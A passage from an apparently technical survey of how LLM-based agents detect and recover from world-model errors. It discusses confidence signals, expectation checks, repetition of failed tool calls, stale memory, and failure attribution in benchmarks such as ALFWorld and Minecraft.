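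The gate only requires that better predictions get higher scores, which is a weaker condition than calibration. When Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of predictions, the one with higher confidence was more accurate in 66% of pairs in ALFWorld and 70% in ScienceWorld, compared with 50% for guessing. So the gate filters out some bad predictions but lets many through.

Confidence can be an even weaker signal of error. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model that predicted what users of a Luxembourgish platform would like. It was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Its average confidence was 0.75 when it was right and 0.72 when it was wrong, so discarding low-confidence predictions would have removed almost as many right predictions as wrong ones.

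Token probabilities measure a model's confidence in a particular wording. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) says they work well for multiple-choice questions, where one token is the whole answer, but do not directly measure whether the meaning of a longer answer is right. Asking the model how sure it is gives a different signal, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that either signal can be well calibrated when the other is not.

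It may be better to measure confidence only over the outcomes that matter. *MLE-World* (2026) does this for a model that predicts what a machine-learning program will do before it runs. The model predicts the type of error, and the system computes confidence from the probabilities of the possible types, ignoring the rest of the text. For the chest, this would mean comparing the probabilities of "opens" and "stays shut", which would show the model's doubt by giving a confidence of 0.5 instead of 0.97.

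But this does not help if the model is confident about the outcome itself. Stored successes can make it confident in a wrong prediction. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the agent tried to take a soap bottle from a bin. Its memory contained a successful attempt to take another soap bottle from a shelf, and the world model predicted success, but nothing happened. After 20 successful deployments, the shop agent's world model would likewise confidently predict that command D will work, even on the morning after an update has changed it. The agent can discover the error only by acting and comparing the outcome with the prediction.

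### Calling the planner only when something unexpected happens

Comparing predictions with outcomes can also reduce how often an agent calls the language model. A ReAct agent calls the model before every action. Planning several actions at once saves calls, but the later actions then can't take account of what the earlier ones reveal. In *As Expected?*, Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026) have the model plan up to five actions in one call and write down the expected outcome of each. As long as the outcomes match, the harness carries out the next action without calling the model. At the first mismatch, it discards the remaining actions and calls the model again with the latest observation.

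In text games, the harness converts the expected and observed text into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and counts them as a match if their similarity is above 0.6, where 1 means identical. When observations are images, a model that can read images makes the comparison.

The harness does not check actions meant to gather information, such as looking inside a drawer, because the agent has no basis for predicting what it will see. This avoids the false alarm about the egg in the fridge. The harness also discards any actions the agent had planned to take with the contents, since the model chose them before it knew what was there. In text games, 64% of actions needed no check.

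In one ScienceWorld task, an agent without these checks tried to put a cup into a closed oven. The game rejected the action, but the agent had already planned its next actions, so it switched the oven on and waited with the cup still outside. With the checks, the harness stopped the plan after the rejected action, and the agent opened the oven and tried again.

The next table gives Zhu and colleagues' average scores out of 100. The third environment, EB-Habitat, is a simulated household that the agent sees through images. The saving is the reduction in price-weighted tokens compared with planning one action per call.

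| Environment | One action per call | Several actions, no checks | Several actions with checks | Saving with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 88.8 | 83.6 | 88.6 | 35% |
| ScienceWorld | 89.4 | 82.6 | 88.9 | 31% |
| EB-Habitat | 66.9 | 56.6 | 67.8 | 29% |

The checks recovered nearly all the performance the agent lost by planning several actions at once. How many calls this saves depends on how often the harness has to stop. In one ALFWorld example, the agent needed two calls instead of five to take five actions.

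Zhu and colleagues also tested a version that called the model again only when the environment reported a failure. It used fewer tokens but scored 3.7 points lower than the full system in ALFWorld and 5.2 points lower in ScienceWorld. This is direct evidence that comparing outcomes with expectations reveals problems that the environment doesn't report.

The system replans after a mismatch but never revises a rule. An agent that wrongly believes a cup can go into a closed oven may therefore make the same mistake in its next task. The checks also come after the action, so they can't prevent irreversible damage. And if the agent neither predicts nor observes whether the salad gets contaminated, every step can match its expectation while the plan fails.

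### Checks that the agent writes for itself

An agent that can program can write more precise checks. In *Predictive Code Worlds*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.8-Flash write programs to control simulated robots. For each part of a task, the model also wrote a check that measures some quantity, and the check includes the values that would mean success and those that would mean the most likely failure. One check measures how far a drawer's handle has moved from its closed position and returns "pass", "fail" or, if the robot can't see the handle, "unknown".

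The same model writes both the program and the check that tests it, so both may contain the same mistake. A faulty check can also make the robot undo work that was fine. The system therefore ignores each check until it has proved accurate on failures caused on purpose. In half of the development trials, the system makes the robot drop an object or pushes a drawer back, then counts how often the check was right. The system uses a check's "fail" results only if they were right at least 80% of the time, over at least five cases. For "pass" results the threshold is 90%, because if the check wrongly accepts a failed step, the robot will build on it.

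These tests exposed a mistake in the drawer check. The model had first counted the drawer as open if the handle had moved more than 5 cm. When the system deliberately pushed the drawer back, the drawer stayed open by about 5.5 cm, which passed the check even though a bowl wouldn't fit. Only 13 of the check's 20 "pass" results were right. After the model raised the limit to 10 cm, 38 of 41 "pass" results and all 11 "fail" results were right.

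Ordinary trials would rarely have produced this evidence, because the programs seldom failed at the points where the checks applied. Of 42 checks for six tasks, ordinary trials provided enough evidence to trust the "fail" result of only one. Adding deliberate failures raised the number to 13, so the robot would still not act on a "fail" result from the other 29.

The checks that qualified raised the success rate from 69% to 80% when something went wrong during a movement, such as the robot dropping an object. When a completed step came undone later, for example because the drawer slid shut while the robot was fetching the bowl, success rose from 11% to 29%. With the checks switched off, the same programs succeeded only 14% of the time, so most of that gain came from acting on the checks. The disturbances in the final test were of the same kinds as those the system had practised on, so the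 results don't show how well the checks would detect unanticipated kinds of failure.

### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if real errors are rare. Suppose that 1% of an agent's steps involve a real error in its world model. A detector catches 95% of these errors and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other steps. Over 10,000 steps, the results would be:

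| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model wrong | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| World model right | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16%, are real. An agent that rewrote a rule after every alarm would usually be changing a correct rule.

Catching all 100 errors would raise the share of real alarms only slightly, to 17%, while reducing false alarms from 5% to 1% of the correct steps would raise it to 49%. The share also depends on how common errors are. If an update made the world model wrong on 20% of steps, 83% of the original detector's alarms would be real.

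Error messages are a less reliable sign of a false rule in the online shop, where 15% of correct commands fail because of the network. If 1% of commands were based on a false rule, those commands would cause only about 6% of errors, even if every one of them failed.

A detector's measured accuracy can be misleading if errors were common in the test. In Zhu and colleagues' image-based environment, 89% of the mismatches reported by the checking model were real, but 232 of the 300 actions in their sample had failed. The model judged 202 of those correctly, but only 44 of the 68 actions that had succeeded. If the other 24 were false alarms, which would match the reported 89%, the false-alarm rate was 35%. If the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same but only 1% of actions failed, about 2% of the model's alarms would be real.

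The same caution applies to the robot's checks, because deliberate failures make errors more common than in normal use. A "fail" result that is right 80% of the time in development could be right much less often in normal use. This problem did not appear in the final tests, where no trusted check reported a failure on a step the researchers knew was still complete.

A second check can make an alarm much more informative. If the detector in the table checked each step twice and its mistakes were independent, 78% of double alarms would be real. But repeating the same check may repeat the same mistake. In the shop, running D again during an hour-long network fault would produce a second error without making the rule any more likely to be false.

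## What language models do with failure messages and stored failure records

A harness that adds a failed action and its result to the context relies on the model to change its belief. In experiments, the model often doesn't, both within a single task and when the agent carries notes from one task to the next.

### A belief that outlasts the observation

In one household task, an agent looking for a knife went to a table, and the environment's reply listed a knife on it. The agent then reasoned that it still had to find a knife and searched elsewhere. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 cases like this from the text game ALFWorld, some from an agent trained on example solutions and others from an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

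To measure what the agent believed, they added a yes-or-no question to its history, such as whether the key is in the box. They then compared the scores (logits) that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the next word. If L is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", the belief value is

A = y × [L(history, question) − L(no history, question)]

where y is +1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no. The subtraction removes any general tendency to answer that question one way. Suppose the true answer is yes, and the model favours "no" by 1.5 with the history but favours "yes" by 0.5 without it. Then A is −2, and the negative sign means that the belief is wrong.

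Wang and colleagues asked the question at three points. Before the action, the belief value was near zero, meaning the agent had no firm belief. After the action, but before the result arrived, the agent had a strong and wrong belief. For both kinds of agent, the belief then moved slightly toward the truth after the observation but stayed wrong. This is belief inertia, where the agent keeps the expectation it formed when it acted even after an observation contradicts it.

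When the researchers added a correct description of the environment's state to the history, the measured belief became correct and both agents completed more tasks. The agents could therefore act on a correct belief once they had one, although the description may also have contained more information than the observation they had ignored.

The 100 cases don't show how common belief inertia is, because the researchers chose cases in which the agent had ignored an observation. The cases also concern state beliefs, such as where a knife is. An agent might find it even harder to give up a rule that has worked 20 times, but the experiment did not test that.

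The proposed remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update, has the agent write down before each action what it expected its last action to do, how the observation compares, and a revised description of the state. This description replaces the growing history in the next prompt. For a ReAct agent using DeepSeek V3.2, success on unseen ALFWorld tasks rose from 47.6% to 49.8%, or about three more tasks out of 134. Prompting the same model to reflect several times used more reasoning tokens and reached 46.3%. The gains were larger for small models trained to use the method. After training on example solutions, Qwen2.5-3B solved 45% of unseen ScienceWorld tasks with the method and 14% without it.

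The model writes the estimate with the observation already in the prompt, so despite its name, the estimate is not a prediction made in advance. Some of the gain may instead come from the shorter context, since the method reduced Qwen2.5-3B's total tokens per task from 1,213 to 893. A long history uses more tokens and also contains text that the model can copy.

### How a failure record can encourage repetition

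Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether recording a failed call makes a model less likely to write that call again. The measure is called corrective gain:

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, e)

Here a is the failed call, C is the context before it, e is the error message, and π is the probability that the model writes the call. The record makes the model less likely to repeat the call if G is positive and more likely if G is negative.

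Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with twelve tools. Each failed call was a correct call with one mistake added, such as a missing argument, so all the models faced the same errors. G was negative for every model and for at least 90% of the test cases. On average, each token of the failed call became about 2.8 times as likely after the failure. The effect per token was about the same when three of the models repaired short Python programs.

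The effect is clearer when the model has only four options: the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. The average probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. Across models, the probability after the failure ranged from 0.25 to 0.88. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it. Two of the six models never reproduced it.

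To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply, "Call recorded." The failed call still became much more likely, which accounted for 83% of the total effect in the office tasks. Most of the effect therefore came from having the call's text in the context, where the model could copy it. The error message itself made repetition slightly more likely in the office tasks and slightly less likely in program repair. The correct call also became more likely, because it shares most of its text with the failed one, but the increase was smaller.

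The next table shows how changes to the record affected two of the models, SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. The numbers are changes in the natural log of the probability of repeating the call, so an increase of 0.7 doubles that probability.

| Change to the standard record | Effect on repeating the call |
|---|---|
| Shorten the error message to a category | −0.3 (not clearly different from zero) |
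| Add the tool's expected arguments and a hint | −0.2 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Add an instruction not to repeat failed calls | +0.1 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Quote the failed call in the error message | +0.7 |
| Record the same failure twice | +3.3 |
| Replace the call with a description of what went wrong | −16.4 |
| Replace the call with "attempt 1 failed" | −18.6 |

Improving the error messages made almost no difference, but removing the call's text had a very large effect. A bare "attempt 1 failed" worked at least as well as a description, so the benefit did not depend on the wording.

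Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B work through 24 office tasks on its own, always choosing the most likely next token.

| What the harness does after a failure | Failed actions that repeat an earlier failure | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and its error message | 31% | 42% |
| Keep both and add an instruction not to repeat | 24% | 58% |
| Delete the failed step | 80% | 33% |
| Replace the call with a description | 16% | 33% |
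| Keep both and block the model from writing the same call | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the failed step led to the most repetition, because it restored the exact context that had produced the failed call, and the model wrote the same call again. An agent that samples its words at random would vary its calls more.

Blocking repeated calls reduced loops but did not help the model finish more tasks. In one task, the model was stuck on a file-writing call with a badly formatted argument. When that call was blocked, the model wrote it again with pieces of the error message as an extra argument. In addition, 18% of the model's actions were ordinary prose where the harness needed a call. With the instruction not to repeat, the model completed four more tasks but showed no clear fall in repetition, and Gumaan does not claim to know why.

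Repeating a failed call is also sometimes reasonable. Every failed call in the first experiment was certain to fail again, but in the online shop a second attempt at command D would work 85% of the time if the network had caused the error. A harness that blocked repeats of every failed call would prevent that retry, so blocking makes more sense for errors that no retry can fix, such as a missing argument.

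These results are for very small models, and the effect seems to weaken with size. Among the three SmolLM2 models, G was −23.9 at 135 million parameters and −13.9 at 1.7 billion. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but that estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion depending on which single model is left out.

### Repetition in a larger model

Larger models can also get stuck. In *MemArbiter*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.6-27B on 134 ALFWorld tasks with three kinds of memory, each limited to 500 or 750 tokens of the prompt. One, flat recency, keeps the latest observations and actions word for word. Another, flat retrieval, selects earlier observations that share words with the goal and the latest step.

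MemArbiter, the third, breaks the history into short items and sorts them into five groups: goals, current state, constraints, past attempts and reference facts. Before each action, it decides whether to show each item in full, shorten it or hide it. Items that have just become relevant can move into full view, and items are demoted only after they have stayed irrelevant for a while.

| Measure (500 tokens / 750 tokens) | MemArbiter | Flat retrieval | Flat recency |
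|---|---|---|---|
| Next action after a failure works | 59.9% / 65.3% | 41.7% / 30.5% | 18.5% / 16.3% |
| Next action repeats the failed one | 26.7% / 20.7% | 47.1% / 52.1% | 80.8% / 82.8% |
| Tasks completed | 82.8% / 92.5% | 61.9% / 67.2% | 50.8% / 52.2% |

The first two rows cover only the 29 or 32 tasks in which all three agents had at least one failure. "Works" means the environment carried out the action, which may not have brought the agent closer to its goal.

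When the prompt included its recent history word for word, the 27-billion-parameter model repeated a failed action about four times out of five. This fits Gumaan's explanation that models copy failed calls, but keeping only recent history also discards older facts that might have suggested a different action. After a failure, MemArbiter increased the share of its memory given to past attempts from 29% to 33% at 500 tokens. Dong and colleagues report an association between this increase and better recovery, not a causal effect, because they did not vary the share on its own.

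### A clean history and an uncorrected error

If failed calls encourage repetition, a harness might rewrite the history as though the mistake had never happened. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) show why this is risky in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills in a plan by looking up and entering values. At 319 points where an agent had entered a wrong value, they saved the exact state, edited the history and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They scored up to three entries that still needed work, usually including the wrong one.

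| History given to the model | Entries correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Original history | 50% |
| Original history plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| Original history plus a note naming the mistake and giving the correct value | 66% |
| History rewritten as though the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

In the last condition, the plan still contained the wrong value, but the rewritten history contained the right answer. A model that copied what it saw would therefore have done better than with the original history. The tested model did worse, perhaps because the history implied that this entry was finished. That can't explain the whole loss, since most of it was on other entries.

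The honest note helped largely because it supplied the correct value. In a separate set of runs, a note with only that value kept most of the gain, while a note that identified the error without giving a replacement had no clear effect. A harness that detects a mismatch usually doesn't have the correct value, so we shouldn't expect an honest error report from it to help this much. The honest note also differed from the rewritten history in form as well as truthfulness, since it arrived as a message from the user.

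A second experiment used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps with a shared database. Pakhomov and colleagues paused an agent after it had changed the database. They then either kept or undid the change, and either kept the success message or replaced it with a failure message. The table gives the share of tasks that the two models then completed.

| Message in the history | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
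|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

The models did best when the message matched the database. The content of a failure message clearly affected these models, unlike the small models in Gumaan's experiment, although the two experiments measured different things. The interaction had the same direction in six other models, but for GPT-4o-mini it was too small to distinguish from zero. The failure message was also more detailed, since it stated that no data had changed, while the success message contained no matching statement about the database.

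A false failure message can cause an agent to repeat a step that already worked. In tasks where the paused step had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message. An agent in the shop could likewise deploy the new version twice if D worked but the reply got lost. Checking which version is live before retrying would prevent this.

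Histories and environments also disagree when researchers have not altered either. In the AgentCE-Bench runs that supplied the saved states, agents declared the task finished 1,074 times. In 393 of those cases, the plan contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as entered. The confirmation meant that the tool had stored the value, but it was no evidence that the value was right.

### Stored lessons that reproduce an error

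A mistake can last longer if the agent turns it into a general lesson and saves it for later tasks. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a loop it calls error reproduction. An agent stores a false rule, follows it in a later task, and saves the transcript of that task. When it looks for lessons in the transcript, it finds actions based on the false rule and writes the same rule again. Deleting the original rule does not break the loop, because the actions based on it remain in the transcripts.

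Their alternative, anti-persistence, keeps transcripts and outcomes but no general lessons. For each new task, the agent retrieves similar past attempts and either uses them directly or turns them into guidance that it discards when the task ends. Wang and colleagues compared this with other kinds of memory using three models (Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B) in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

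| What the agent stores | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ReAct) | 41% |
| Lessons only | 49% |
| Transcripts and lessons | 49% |
| Transcripts only | 54% |
| Transcripts, with temporary lessons for each task | 60% |

Every kind of memory was better on average than none, so the paper's title overstates the finding. But storing lessons alongside transcripts gave worse results than storing transcripts alone. In a closer comparison, agents wrote guidance for each task and then either saved or discarded it. Compared with saving it, discarding it raised Llama-4-Scout's success rate in ALFWorld from 27% to 55% and Qwen3-Coder-Next's from 93% to 96%.

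These results are a reason to be careful about saving lessons, but they don't show that error reproduction caused the difference. To look for error reproduction, Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved that lesson. New lessons were more likely to be flagged if they came from transcripts influenced by flagged lessons, by as much as 55 percentage points in one setting. But hard tasks could produce the same pattern, because an agent might retrieve the same lessons whenever it faces a task it is likely to fail.

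In a more controlled test on 30 AppWorld tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without stored skills, 40% with skills containing a correct rule, and 20% with skills containing a false rule. The difference between having no skills and having skills with a false rule is about one task. The test did not follow the false rules into later tasks, where repeating the errors would add to the harm.

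### Rules about what to avoid

Anti-persistence can also write temporary guidance from failures, in the form "do NOT do X because Y". In one illustration, the agent learns not to heat an object it isn't holding. Such a rule is useful when the failure reveals how the environment works but harmful when the failure was just noise.

Suppose the shop's agent permanently stopped using a command after a single error. If network faults cause errors in 15% of runs, the chance of at least one error in 20 runs is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or about 96%. The agent would almost certainly give up D even though the command worked, and because it would never run D again, it would get no evidence that the rule was wrong.

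Wang and colleagues compared agents that always wrote one kind of guidance with agents that chose the kind according to past results on similar tasks. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the agent that chose did better in both ALFWorld and WebShop than one that always wrote rules about what to avoid. The researchers did not measure how often such rules forbid something that would have worked. Discarding the guidance after each task limits the damage a mistaken rule can do, because a rule against D would not automatically apply to the next deployment.

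### Notes that are out of date

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, test whether a personal assistant built on a language model notices that something a user said earlier is out of date. In one example, a user says that they cycle to work and months later mentions a broken leg. The second statement doesn't contradict the first, but the assistant should stop planning bike rides. There are 400 such scenarios, with three questions about each:

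- The direct question is whether the old information is still true.
- The misleading question assumes that it is, for example by asking for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day.
- The practical question mentions neither fact, for example by asking for a commuting plan.

The best of nine language models, Gemini-3.1-pro from February 2026, gave acceptable answers 55.2% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 15.7% of the time. Newer models may do better, and a user's circumstances differ from a tool's behaviour, but the pattern of errors matters for planners too. When both statements concerned the same fact, such as the user's home city, Gemini-3.1-pro answered 92% of direct questions correctly but only 30% of misleading ones. A planner's notes work much like the misleading questions, because a plan to run D assumes that D still deploys the new version. The planner may never check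 whether that is still true, even if it could answer correctly when asked directly.

Chao and colleagues found that LightMem, the most successful of the existing memory systems they tested, retrieved the new information for 78% of the misleading questions, but even then 99% of its answers were wrong. Part of the problem was how LightMem stored the new information. It found the matching old entry 61% of the time but classified only 3% of those entries as needing an update, so the old and new entries remained side by side with nothing to indicate which was current.

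### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

An agent can also stay wrong while updating its beliefs correctly, if none of the hypotheses it considers is true. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, analyse this using a theory from economics. Let Q(·|a) be the true probabilities of the outcomes of action a, and let each hypothesis θ predict the probabilities Q_θ(·|a). In practical terms, the agent's set of hypotheses is misspecified if, for some action,

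min over θ of KL(Q(·|a) ‖ Q_θ(·|a)) > 0

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly predicted probabilities fit the true ones, and is zero only when the fit is perfect. As data accumulate, the agent's belief settles on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence, averaged over the actions it takes. The agent then chooses the action that looks best under that belief. If that action is the one that produced the data, the agent has no reason to change, and its behaviour is a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

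Suppose an update has stopped D from deploying anything, but the shop's agent blames every error on the network. It considers three possible error rates, 5%, 15% and 30%, and starts by treating them as equally likely. After one error, the 30% rate has a probability of 60%, and after five errors in a row, 97%. The agent is following Bayes' rule correctly, but because it considers no error rate above 30%, its estimate of D's chance of working can never fall below 70%. If the hosting company's web page works only 60% of the time, the agent will keep running D forever.

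The agent needs to add the hypothesis that D no longer works at all. More errors alone don't help, because 30% is already the closest of its current hypotheses to the truth. If the agent had initially given the missing hypothesis a 1% probability and divided the rest equally among the other three, five errors would have raised that 1% to 92%.

An avoidance rule can create a similar trap. The agent can check its beliefs only against the results of actions it takes, so once it stops running D, it no longer gets results that could correct a false belief that D is broken.

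Xu and colleagues apply the theory to flattery, invented facts and deception by language models, so its use here is an analogy. A language model doesn't keep an explicit list of hypotheses and may not update by Bayes' rule. But a harness can impose a similar restriction if it can only retry or replan after a failure, because neither response allows for the possibility that a rule is false. Belief inertia is a different problem, since in those 100 cases the agents did better once they had a correct description of the state. Presenting evidence more clearly may help with belief inertia, but it can't help an agent that can't represent the true explanation.

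### What to keep, compress and mark as dated

A harness should keep a record of all attempts, including successes, outside the prompt. For each attempt, it should store the exact action, the reply, the time, the relevant conditions and the result of any check on the environment. The agent can then use the record to find a cause or write new guidance, which it couldn't do if the harness had kept only a conclusion such as "D is unreliable".

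In the prompt, a short description can usually replace the text of a failed call. The shop's agent might see "Deployment attempt 1 ended in a timeout; the old version is still live." This keeps the unfinished work visible without giving the model a call to copy. Unlike deleting the step, it also doesn't return the model to the context it had before the failure. Gumaan notes that a description can leave out something the model needs, especially if the mistake was in a particular value, so the agent should be able to look up the original call. The harness should never rewrite the attempt as a success unless it has checked that the environment has changed.

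Lessons and rules need a date and a status. Chao and colleagues tested this idea with CUPMEM, a memory system. When new information arrives, a language model reviews related old entries and either keeps each one, replaces it, marks it as stale, or marks the current state as unknown. It also searches for entries that the change might affect indirectly, such as an entry about a commute after someone breaks a leg. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, CUPMEM raised the overall score on *STALE* from 8.7% to 68.0%.

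GPT-4o-mini alone gave no acceptable answers to the misleading questions. CUPMEM gave acceptable answers to more than 75% of them, but to fewer than half of the practical questions. Marking an old note as stale can stop an agent from relying on it, but the agent still has to work out what to do instead.

It is less clear which lessons are worth keeping. In one WebShop test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 checked each new lesson before the agent stored it, and success rose from 39% to 46%. But when the researchers added the approved lessons to an agent that used anti-persistence, its success fell from 56% to 44%. So a lesson may be unsafe to reuse even if a strong model approved it. For the shop, a note such as "D worked 20 times before last night's update and has failed once since" is safer than either "D deploys the new version" or "do not use D", because it doesn't rule out either explanation.

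## Finding out what caused a failure

After one error, the shop's agent can't tell whether an update has changed command D or the network was briefly down, because either could produce the same message. The agent needs another observation whose result depends on the cause, and to choose one it has to know the possible causes.

### Six possible causes

The table gives six reasons why the agent might try to deploy the new version, get an error and find the old version still live.

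| Cause | Example in the shop | Observation that points to it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient noise | The network dropped the connection | D works a few minutes later, with nothing else changed | Retry |
| Faulty execution | The harness cut off the end of the command | The log shows a different command from the one the planner chose | Fix the execution and run the command again |
| Wrong action | The agent guessed at a command that deploys a different service | Another command works under the same conditions | Choose the other command |
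| False state belief | The agent's login has expired | The server reports that nobody is logged in | Correct the belief, log in and replan |
| Wrong rule | An overnight update changed what D does | D keeps failing although the network, login and command are all in order | Revise the rule |
| Flawed plan | The plan ran D before the tests had passed | The agent's own rules predict that this plan will fail | Replan |

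The agent can compare the plan with its rules, and the logged command with the intended one, without contacting the server. Checking the login takes one command. A wrong rule usually takes the most work to confirm, because the agent has to rule out every other cause unless D's help page describes the change.

A single check may not identify the cause. If D works on the second attempt, the cause was probably noise, but another program could have renewed the login in the meantime. If D fails again, the network may still be down. Two causes can also occur together, so an agent may renew an expired login and then discover that D has changed as well.

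A failure can also involve both a wrong action and a wrong rule. If the agent guessed which command to use, it only has to choose another. If it followed a stored rule, it also has to correct the rule, or it will make the same choice next time.

### How often the rules are to blame

The rules may be at fault in only a minority of failures. *UniDomain* (2025) reports why a robot planner that uses written rules failed during planning. In 53.4% of failures, the robot had misidentified or mislocated an object, so it started from a false belief about the state. In 33.3%, the rules lacked an action or property that the task needed, and in 13.3% the robot had misread the goal. Revising the rules would therefore have been the wrong response to two-thirds of these failures. The proportions will differ for an agent that works only with text, because it won't misread images.

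Researchers who study failed transcripts usually ask where the run went wrong rather than why. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task as finding the earliest step whose error made the system fail. *CoLFA* (2026) has a language model compare related steps to distinguish the step that introduced an error from later steps that passed it on, and to disregard errors that the agent corrected. Finding the step narrows the search, but an agent that knows its fourth command went wrong still has to find out whether the network, the login or the rule was at fault.

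### Ruling out the actions first

*Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes XENON, an agent that finds the cause of a failure by elimination. In the game Minecraft, players gather materials and turn them into tools and other items. For each item it needs, XENON chooses to mine, craft or smelt. A separate program, the controller, carries out the action, and XENON learns only whether it succeeded. To get an iron nugget, for example, XENON must have an iron ingot and choose "craft". If the attempt fails, XENON may have chosen the wrong action or lacked a required item, or the controller may have made a mistake.

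XENON stores the required items in a dependency graph. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small language model, predicts most of this graph before play begins, with help from three plans written by people. In its first predictions, only 23% of items had the right requirements, and only 8% also had the right quantities. The model gave 57% of items at least one unnecessary requirement and omitted a necessary one for 57%. It also invented items that don't exist in the game, and 23% of items depended on one of these.

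For each action a and item v, XENON counts the successes S(a, v) and the failures F(a, v). It treats the action as invalid for that item if

F(a, v) ≥ S(a, v) + x₀

where x₀ is 2 by default. An action that has never worked becomes invalid after two failures, and one that has worked three times becomes invalid after five. If an action has worked before and is still valid, XENON uses it again. Otherwise, the language model chooses among the actions that XENON has not ruled out.

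Once all three actions are invalid, XENON infers that the graph is wrong. Suppose the graph wrongly lists iron ore and a crafting table as the requirements for an iron nugget, so the agent never brings an ingot. The failures might build up like this:

| Failures with "mine" | Failures with "craft" | Failures with "smelt" | XENON's inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | "Mine" is invalid |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | "Craft" is invalid too |
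| 2 | 2 | 2 | The required items are wrong |

The second inference is mistaken, since "craft" is the right action and failed only because the ingot was missing. XENON therefore resets all the nugget's counts to zero when it revises the requirements. The old failures occurred under the wrong requirements, so they are not evidence against "craft" under the new ones.

The elimination works only if the right action is among the options and the controller is fairly reliable. If failures are independent, a controller that fails at a correct action 15% of the time will fail twice in a row about 2% of the time. A controller that fails half the time will fail twice in a row 25% of the time, so XENON will often rule out the right action. A higher x₀ makes this less likely but wastes more attempts on wrong actions.

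### Guessing the missing requirement

XENON derives new requirements for an item from items it has already obtained, without asking the language model. It picks the three with the most similar names and combines their requirements. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the three items closest to an iron nugget are an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and an iron shovel. Together these need iron ore, coal, a furnace, iron ingots, sticks and a crafting table. The combined list includes the ingot that the nugget requires, along with items it doesn't need.

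If the next attempt works, XENON replaces its guess with the items the game used up. One success is therefore enough to correct the requirements, while repeated failures can only show that they are wrong. A list with too many items therefore does little harm, provided the controller can gather them all. XENON also increases the quantities after each revision, in case the agent had the right materials but too few of them.

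If XENON still cannot obtain an item after more than three revisions, it treats the item as possibly non-existent. It removes the item from the requirements of everything that depended on it and guesses new requirements for those items. The item might also be real but hard to get, so XENON tries again with eight of every material it has previously used to make something.

### How much XENON learned

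Lee and colleagues measured the share of 67 items for which the graph's requirements were exactly right, using two versions of Minecraft with different controllers. In MineRL, the controller is STEVE-1, a neural network that plays from the screen image, while in Mineflayer it is hand-written code that is much more competent. After 400 episodes, XENON's accuracy was about 0.6 in MineRL and 0.9 in Mineflayer.

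XENON was compared with a self-correction agent, which showed the language model its recent failures and asked it for new requirements and actions. This agent levelled off at about 0.4 in both versions, as did DECKARD, which never revised its predicted requirements.

In a third version, played entirely in text, the controller never failed. The researchers altered the rules by replacing some required items, changing which action worked for some items, or both. XENON's accuracy after 3,000 steps stayed at about 0.97 however many rules they altered, while the other agents got worse. They also replaced parts of XENON to see which ones mattered:

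| Who corrects the requirements | Who corrects the actions | Original rules | Requirements altered | Actions altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XENON | XENON | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| XENON | Language model | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| XENON | Nobody | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Language model | XENON | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Nobody | XENON | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
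| Nobody | Nobody | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

When the researchers changed which actions worked, correcting the requirements helped little unless XENON also corrected the actions. An agent that has the right materials but takes the wrong action still fails, and it can't learn the requirements without a success.

Self-correction was no better than no correction in the two main Minecraft experiments, but it helped in other tests. When the requirements had changed, the language model's corrections raised accuracy from 0.13 to 0.30. In a simpler cooking game, where the agent had to find the right tool and command for each step of a recipe, the self-correcting agent succeeded in 75% of episodes, compared with 9% for DECKARD and 100% for XENON.

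### What a weak controller can hide

XENON failed most clearly on six items that require redstone, a mineral used in compasses and pistons. It learned the requirements for all six in the text version and for five in Mineflayer, but for none in MineRL. The MineRL controller could make these items, since it obtained them in 75% of attempts when given the correct graph.

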